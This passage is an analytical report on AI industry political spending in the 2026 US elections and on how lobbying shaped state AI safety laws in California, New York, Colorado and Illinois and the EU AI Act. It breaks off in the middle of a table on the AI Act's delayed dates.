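Better evidence may come from the new Congress. Lau and colleagues are tracking Democrats' promises to investigate ties between the White House and the industry, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has joked about how many subpoenas there will be. The White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, but companies hold their own messages and copies of drafts. Call records could show whether Musk spoke to Trump before or after the cancellation in May, and marked-up drafts would show which companies asked for the changes that followed.

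## Campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

One phone call can delay an executive order, but a bill depends on hundreds of legislators. In 2026 the AI industry and its critics both spent heavily to influence which legislators were elected, mostly through two networks of super PACs. One network favors light federal rules and the other favors stricter ones. People who work at AI companies fund both.

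### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Federal law lets an ordinary political action committee give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations could spend unlimited amounts on elections if they acted independently of candidates.

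Super PACs have to report their donors and advertising to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code don't have to name their donors, and they can pass money to a super PAC. The public record then names the nonprofit but not its donors, which is why critics call such funds "dark money". Both AI networks include a nonprofit of this kind.

### The two networks

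Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker based on FEC records. The network advocates a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and in October it added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres.

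This structure copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Andreessen Horowitz also funds, as do the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple (The Intercept (2026)). Leading the Future also borrowed Fairshake's advertising strategy. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's ads were to cover subjects like immigration and jobs, even if they never mentioned AI. A candidate's win after such a campaign is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

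Public First began as a response to the AI industry's campaign spending. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

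Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and again in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation may be used to influence any candidate's election. The donations could still help pay for election spending indirectly, because a group that gets its education budget from one donor can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei and five of his Anthropic colleagues also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

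Both networks have faced complaints about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First for raising most of its election money through a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future names its main donors, but the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, told the FEC in May that the network's two party arms had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

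### Other political money

The AI networks were large for single-issue groups but small compared with the biggest donors. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 election and Fairshake spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that about $224 million of Musk's money went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Meta has its own super PACs, which work mainly on state races. It put $45 million into one and was putting $65 million into two more by February (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026).

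AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) puts outside spending by all groups in those races at about $4 billion, so the AI share was around 2%.

Lobbying budgets are smaller but recur every year. Companies report their federal lobbying spending each quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, the last full year. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. The reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but do not divide the spending between them, so Meta's total covers privacy, competition and child safety as well as AI. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was roughly eight times OpenAI's lobbying spending for 2025.

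### The Bores race

Both networks campaigned hard in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran on mandatory incident reports and independent tests for frontier models. He was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. Its ads attacked his past job at the data company Palantir, although Palantir's leaders are among the network's own donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's complaint.

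Micah Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Later figures in Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"* give Bores 34%. The other candidates shared roughly a quarter of the vote.

| Spender | Amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | $15.0 million | For Bores |
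| You Can Push Back (funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen) | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC (funded by AI workers and others) | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | $8.2 million | Against Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | At least $10 million | For Lasher |

Counting all the big spenders in the table, the two sides were close to even, with about $21 million for Bores and at least $18 million helping Lasher. The usual summary, $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him, leaves some of them out and makes it look as though he lost despite a large advantage. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Kathy Hochul and his mentor, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

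The result alone cannot establish whether Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the network entered the race in November to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by bringing national coverage and sympathetic donors, or he may have gained despite them. He lost by four or five points, so he would have won if two or three voters in every hundred had switched to him from Lasher. Eight million dollars of ads could plausibly have moved that many people in a primary, and so could the $15 million on his side.

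The result is also poor evidence that Democratic voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher supported a national moratorium on data centre construction, and in his victory speech he said he would take no cues from "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. If the industry wanted a friendlier vote in Congress, its spending probably achieved little.

There is better evidence that the attack drew money to Leading the Future's opponents and led some of its supporters to pull back. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days before 30 June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash. Brockman later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

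### Why the published totals disagree

Press reports give figures from $37 million to $140 million for Leading the Future and from $23 million to $80 million for Public First. The figures differ mostly because the reports count different things.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised or committed, by the network's own account | $140 million committed | More than $80 million by 30 June |
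| Money received, in FEC records | $80.8 million | About $29 million (both party arms, to 30 September) |
| Total spending, in press counts after the election | At least $54 million | $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, in FEC records | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

The last row gives the fairest comparison. Public First's figure is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), both from 1 December. Leading the Future spent about $11 million more than Public First on federal races, which reverses the order in the press counts. Public First's $63 million probably includes public education and issue advertising by its nonprofit. Leading the Future's $54 million probably includes state contests, such as the more than $2 million it spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor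 of Florida.

Money received also fits the press counts better than money committed. Subtracting $54 million from $80.8 million leaves about $27 million, close to the "just over $20M" that Stan says the network still has. Citation Needed's tracker lists the network's remaining cash as zero, probably because of a gap in the data.

Smaller differences between totals come from dates and scope. At the end of June, CNBC (2026) counted at least $44 million from the two largest networks, while Fortune (2026) reported more than $50 million a few days earlier because it included smaller groups. Totals can also differ for a finished race. In October, Citation Needed listed $13.2 million in Public First spending on Bores, but Transformer's tracker listed $15.03 million in December. The primary was long over, so the likely cause is late or amended reports, or different counting rules.

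### Why win rates mislead

Both networks claimed success in November. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and his network could cite the election to the House of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written major state AI laws. Leading the Future had been claiming victories since the spring, when candidates it supported won primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois (Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company says it is independent of the network, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

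On win rates alone, Leading the Future did much better. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won, or 85%, against 10 of 17 for Public First, or 59%, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled. But a group can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose that candidates in safe seats win 97% of the time, candidates in competitive seats win 30% of the time, and no group's money changes any result:

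| Invented example | Safe-seat candidates | Competitive candidates | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 8 | 41 of 48 |
| Group B | 7 | 10 | 10 of 17 |

These groups match the real win rates without influencing any race. Their numbers of safe seats are made up, but Leading the Future did favour safe seats. In the spring it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both Trump-endorsed frontrunners in Republican states (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Public First also supported Hern, so his result counts toward both sides' win rates.

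According to OpenSecrets, more than 90% of House members who seek another term usually win, and about 85% did even in 2010, a very bad year for Democrats. The 85% win rate of the candidates Leading the Future backed is therefore unremarkable, although some of them were newcomers.

Its record in close races was poor. Its largest general-election spending was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates who each received more than $500,000 in support from American Mission also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. These losses don't prove that the money was useless either, because Republicans were losing across the country. In the PaidForPolitics count, 3% of the general-election money from the largest Republican Senate group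 went to the winning side, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Better advertising is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The AI groups mostly avoided such tests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, before they spent some of the money for Graham. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race.

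White's *Election results* reports that, as of election night, crypto and AI super PACs had achieved their goal in 80 of 88 primaries (91%). But only 72% of the money they spent on primaries had gone to the winning side, because they lost some of their most expensive contests.

### What research says about campaign spending

Candidates who are likely to win attract money, so comparing winners' and losers' budgets exaggerates the effect of spending. The economist Steven Levitt tried to remove this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) by studying rematches in House races, where the candidates' personal qualities stayed much the same while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by about a third of a percentage point at most.

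In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact. The average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded.

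Kalla and Broockman found, however, that contact could change votes in primaries and ballot measures, probably because voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the choices. This makes the networks' preference for primaries sensible and is one reason not to dismiss the $8 million against Bores.

Most of the 49 experiments tested personal contact and mail, while super PACs spend much of their money on television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, compared places that saw different amounts of advertising and found that ads move votes, with a much larger effect in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. Overall, the research suggests that a few million dollars matters most in a crowded primary for an open seat and very little in a general election where most voters choose by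 party.

Donations can also get donors more attention from officials after an election. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group told an office that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet them. The donors were ordinary contributors and the study did not measure votes, so the study is better evidence about access than about policy.

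Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission. Both legislators already held views their supporters liked, so this support is weak evidence that either changed position. Candidates can also break with their backers, as Donalds did when he backed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed, after it had spent heavily to support him.

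### Legislators who stay silent

Election results don't show how many legislators avoided AI safety because they feared being targeted as Bores was. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on the issue. If the threat works, the group doesn't need to spend money against those lawmakers, so FEC records won't show its effect on them.

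The precedent is Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost. Politicians could see his defeat as a warning, even though Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown might have lost anyway. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 has weakened the example.

Legislators may also fear voters more than donors, as Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted in NDTV Profit. He has an interest in saying so, but dozens of Democrats ran against the technology industry and won. Fear of attack ads can also push legislators towards regulation, since Public First and another pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, both paid for ads against candidates. A member who votes to override state laws could become a target in the next primary.

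Sponsorship of audit bills in the new Congress will be one way to test whether fear of the networks keeps members silent. If members who expect a hard primary in 2028 sponsor these bills as often as similar members who are retiring or have safe nominations, that fear is probably not holding many of them back.

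## How industry pressure changed state AI laws

Industry influence is easier to study in state legislatures than in Congress, where a member's decision not to sponsor a bill leaves outsiders nothing to examine. Several states have passed laws on advanced AI, and their legislatures publish each version of a bill. Comparing those versions with companies' letters makes it possible to measure preference attainment, or how closely the final law matches what the companies wanted.

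### California's SB 1047

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the March version would have set up a new state body to oversee developers. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the start-up investor Y Combinator, many Californian start-ups and the state's Chamber of Commerce.

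Anthropic (2024) took a position in between, writing to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024 that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should not prescribe them or fine companies before any harm had happened. It also argued that a company should share liability if its weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

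Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The amendments, described in Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, removed the planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance", as the earlier text had required.

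There is strong evidence that lobbying changed the bill's text. Anthropic made its requests three weeks before the amendments, several of the amendments match them, and Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" (Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024)). But some of the August amendments made the bill stricter. Auditors would have to follow binding state rules and could be fined for lying, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports.

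The concessions did not satisfy most opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for the improvements but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill after the amendments. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### The governor's stated reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two main objections to the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. Second, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he said a California-only law might be justified if Congress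 failed to act.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which provides a test of those reasons. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 therefore focuses on the biggest companies even more than SB 1047 did, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size was probably not decisive on its own. The difference was in the duties, which were much lighter in SB 53.

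That fits Governor Newsom's complaint about stringent standards, but he could also have been responding to industry. In his veto message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto, though this shows only that it agreed with him.

### What changed between the two California bills

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 | Change |
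|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; state may sue for damages | No duty of care | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down before training starts | None | Dropped |
| Audits | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weakened |
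| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, including contractors' | Protects employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |

If a dropped provision counts as 1, a weakened one as 0.5 and an unchanged one as 0, industry scored 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

The bills' wording differs more than the table shows. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires them to report unauthorised access or theft only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit.

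SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in two respects. As amended in August, SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 lets it fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow a safety framework. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The 75% score doesn't reflect either difference because it covers only provisions that were in SB 1047.

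### Scoring one company's requests

The 75% figure is also based on the assumption that "industry" wanted all six provisions gone. In its letter, Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove audits or the ability to shut a model down. Scoring the outcome against the letter avoids that guess. The table covers 14 of the 15 changes listed in the letter, leaving out one that only clarified the rules on external testing. A request scores 1 if the text met it, 0.5 if the text met part of it and 0 if the text did not meet it.

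| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalise only a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements or imminent danger | 0.5 | 1 |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the plan in judging reasonable care | 1 | 0 |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop uniform pricing rules | 1 | 1 |
| Drop checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | 0 | 1 |
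| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Require less exact testing plans | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove criminal penalties | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow the definition of critical harm | 0 | 1 |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exempt smaller modifications of another developer's model | 0.5 | 1 |
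| Stop treating deletion of a model as a remedy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 0 | 1 |
| **Total out of 14** | **6.5 (46%)** | **12.5 (89%)** |

SB 1047's score of 46% depends heavily on how partial concessions are counted. If each 0.5 became 0, the score would be 21%, and if each became 1, it would be 71%, so the 46% is best quoted with that range. SB 53 would score between 86% and 93% under the same changes, so it was close to what Anthropic had wanted a year earlier.

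### What the scores hide

The biggest problem is giving Anthropic's requests equal weight. The only one that SB 53 did not meet at all was shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. The final law was therefore milder than Anthropic's plan on this central point, and trade associations or other developers are more likely than Anthropic to have caused that change.

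The scores also do not show why a provision disappeared. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published a report in June 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out some of their recommendations, which included transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Legislators could have dropped liability and the shutdown rule because the report recommended other measures, even if no company had asked them to. But Newsom chose the experts, and one of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Because a governor can choose advisers who already share one side's doubts, it is hard to separate the influence of expert advice from that of industry pressure.

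Outside audits are a clearer case. A 2025 draft of SB 53 included them, but legislators removed them in September, shortly before the final vote. The experts had published their report months earlier, so pressure at the end of the session is a more plausible explanation for the timing.

A law can match a company's request exactly without the company having influenced it. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, and SB 53 allows 15 days. The EU's AI Act also sets a 15-day deadline for most reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so California's legislators could have taken the number from there.

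How well the industry did also depends on what it wanted. Eight business groups, including TechNet, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the California Chamber of Commerce, formally opposed SB 53. If they wanted no law, they got what they wanted in 2024 but lost in 2025, when the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7. If they expected some law and wanted a light one, they did well.

### New York's RAISE Act

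New York's governor, unlike California's, can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. The governor and legislators settle the details in private talks after the public votes. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the governor's changes | Change |
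|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Kept |

Opponents scored 1.5 out of 3 on these three provisions. The final law also created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which industry had little reason to want. California's SB 53 probably weakened New York's RAISE Act as much as direct lobbying did, because opponents could ask why New York should go further than California. It is less clear what Governor Hochul would have signed if California had passed a stronger law.

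### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado's law dealt with a different risk. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), it put duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" systems for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed it until June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the law, so the original duties never took effect.

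None of the duties in Colorado's AI law took effect, so by that measure its opponents succeeded completely. The lawsuits were not the only cause, because the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law and legislators had already delayed it once. The lawsuits probably affected the timing by giving officials a reason not to wait any longer. Colorado's experience is a reason for forecasters not to count a law as secure before its main duties take effect.

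### Laws that industry groups failed to stop

Illinois copied the California and New York laws and added to them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it unanimously. It requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both duties start on 1 January 2028, when Illinois will reach step 3 of the scale.

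WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet objected to the audits in the Illinois bill because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements. Legislators kept the audits. The article also says that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law. However, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the Illinois requirement the first of any kind, so the claim about New York should be checked against the statute.

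Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak one. SB 1047's audits shared this weakness only in part.

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 in 2026 despite a trade group's request for a veto. Two years earlier, his veto threat had stopped a broader AI bill. The failed request is a poor measure of the group's influence on SB 5's content, because groups ask for vetoes only after the legislature has finished writing a bill. By then, the group may already have won most of the amendments it wanted.

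California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which anyone auditing compliance with state AI law must join from 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA opposed them, arguing that California would have its own auditing system before national and international standards were ready.

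According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), neither of California's new AI laws requires developers to have an audit, although having one can reduce a company's legal liability. Headlines such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* made the laws sound stronger than they are. They regulate auditors, so California's score stays at 3. Newsom went further nine days later with an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

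Another California law from that month, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom also signed a union-backed bill, opposed by the Chamber of Commerce, that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before.

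### Why some laws survived

The clearest difference between these bills is whether a frontier developer supported them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and sent representatives to the signing in Illinois, and OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill. SB 1047 had lukewarm support from Anthropic at best, and xAI sued over Colorado's law. An endorsement makes it harder for trade groups to claim that nobody can comply. But companies also endorse bills because they are mild or likely to pass, so some of the correlation would exist even if endorsements had no effect.

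Having an existing law to copy also helps legislators. Developers already had to prepare frameworks and reports for California and New York, so the main new requirement in Illinois was the audit. The Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, which gives companies a reason to follow the strictest of the three laws everywhere. An earlier law can also limit how strict later ones are, as California's SB 53 seems to have done in New York.

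Governors' ambitions explain less about state AI laws than they seem to. Newsom and Pritzker are both potential presidential candidates, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. But Newsom was just as ambitious when he vetoed SB 1047. Ambition may have made him want a national reputation on AI safety, but it does not explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other.

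Public attention changed more between 2024 and 2026, and it could explain both Newsom's reversal on automated firing and his new interest in audits. It explains Illinois less well, because the House there voted in May, before the summer's incidents and the election campaign's focus on data centres. California's audits are compulsory for children's safety but voluntary for frontier models. Both bills reached Newsom in the same month, so public concern about AI in general cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that voters can more easily picture chatbots harming children.

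### Two readings of company support

Companies may sincerely support these laws because they believe the risks are real and do not trust competitors to manage them. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, an unusual admission for a company to make to legislators. It then supported an annual audit requirement in Illinois, which went beyond what its letter had proposed.

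Under the strategic interpretation, companies support mild laws to prevent strict ones. SB 53 mostly requires what the largest developers had already promised to do, so it changed little for them but put pressure on rivals that had promised less. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, then praised the three states for creating "a de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House voted, it published a governance framework designed to match their requirements. Meanwhile, its president was funding the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law.

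Companies' support for regulation could be both sincere and strategic, and motives may differ among people in the same company. Support for the Illinois audits is the best evidence of sincerity so far, but companies risked little by giving it in 2026. The audits start in 2028, and the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act would override them, so a company could endorse them and never face one. A developer would give much stronger evidence by opposing federal preemption of the audits, or by hiring an auditor before 2028 and publishing unfavourable findings. If the same companies ask the state or federal government for a delay in 2027, a strategic motive will seem more likely.

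## Industry and government in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The American states that regulate frontier AI deal with the same companies and copy one another's laws, so comparing them shows little about how a political system affects regulation. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China differ much more. Of the three, only the EU has binding rules for developers that focus on loss of control and other large-scale harm, even though it has the most veto points. An EU law needs the agreement of many national governments and a parliament, whereas a British government with a majority can pass almost any bill it wants, and Chinese regulators can write binding rules without a vote in the legislature.

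### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 member governments, then amend the proposal. Negotiators from the three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. To approve a law, the Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking one takes at least four governments representing more than 35%.

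The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). That was about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and placed no duties specifically on general-purpose models. France proposed adding such duties in 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", then the usual term for general-purpose models.

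### The fight over general-purpose models

In autumn 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed stricter duties for "high-impact" models only, including tests before release and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy then turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting on 9 November two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments proposed codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, in a paper described in Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports that another meeting on 27 November made no progress.

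Taylor Wessing, a law firm, attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and an adviser to it, had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister and a founding member of his party. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts his warning that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". He also advised the French government, as a member of its committee on generative AI, while Mistral lobbied it.

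The evidence of industry influence is strongest for France, which had proposed regulating these models 18 months earlier, before Mistral existed. But Macron had supported start-ups since 2017, and the success of ChatGPT had shown him how far behind Europe was, so he might have changed course without hearing from O. Italy had no AI company as prominent as Mistral, so lobbying by a national champion is a weaker explanation there. TIME reported that American companies also lobbied against the rules.

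France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the EU's population but needed a fourth government to block the Act. The Parliament was also under pressure, because it faced elections in June 2024 and a failed negotiation could have delayed the whole law. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

| What the three governments wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
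| No sanctions at first | Duties from August 2025, but no fines for developers until August 2026 |
| Rules for uses of AI, not for the technology | A separate chapter on models, with the heaviest duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |

The Parliament did not get the strict duties it demanded for every model. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they may do the testing themselves, and the Act does not require outside audits. Industry pressure weakened the rules without removing them. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

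### The code of practice and the campaign for delay

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to prove its compliance in some other way.

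A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause. Kraus reports that the Trump administration also lobbied against efforts to implement the Act, and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, in a package of amendments known as the omnibus. It became law in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates:

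| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
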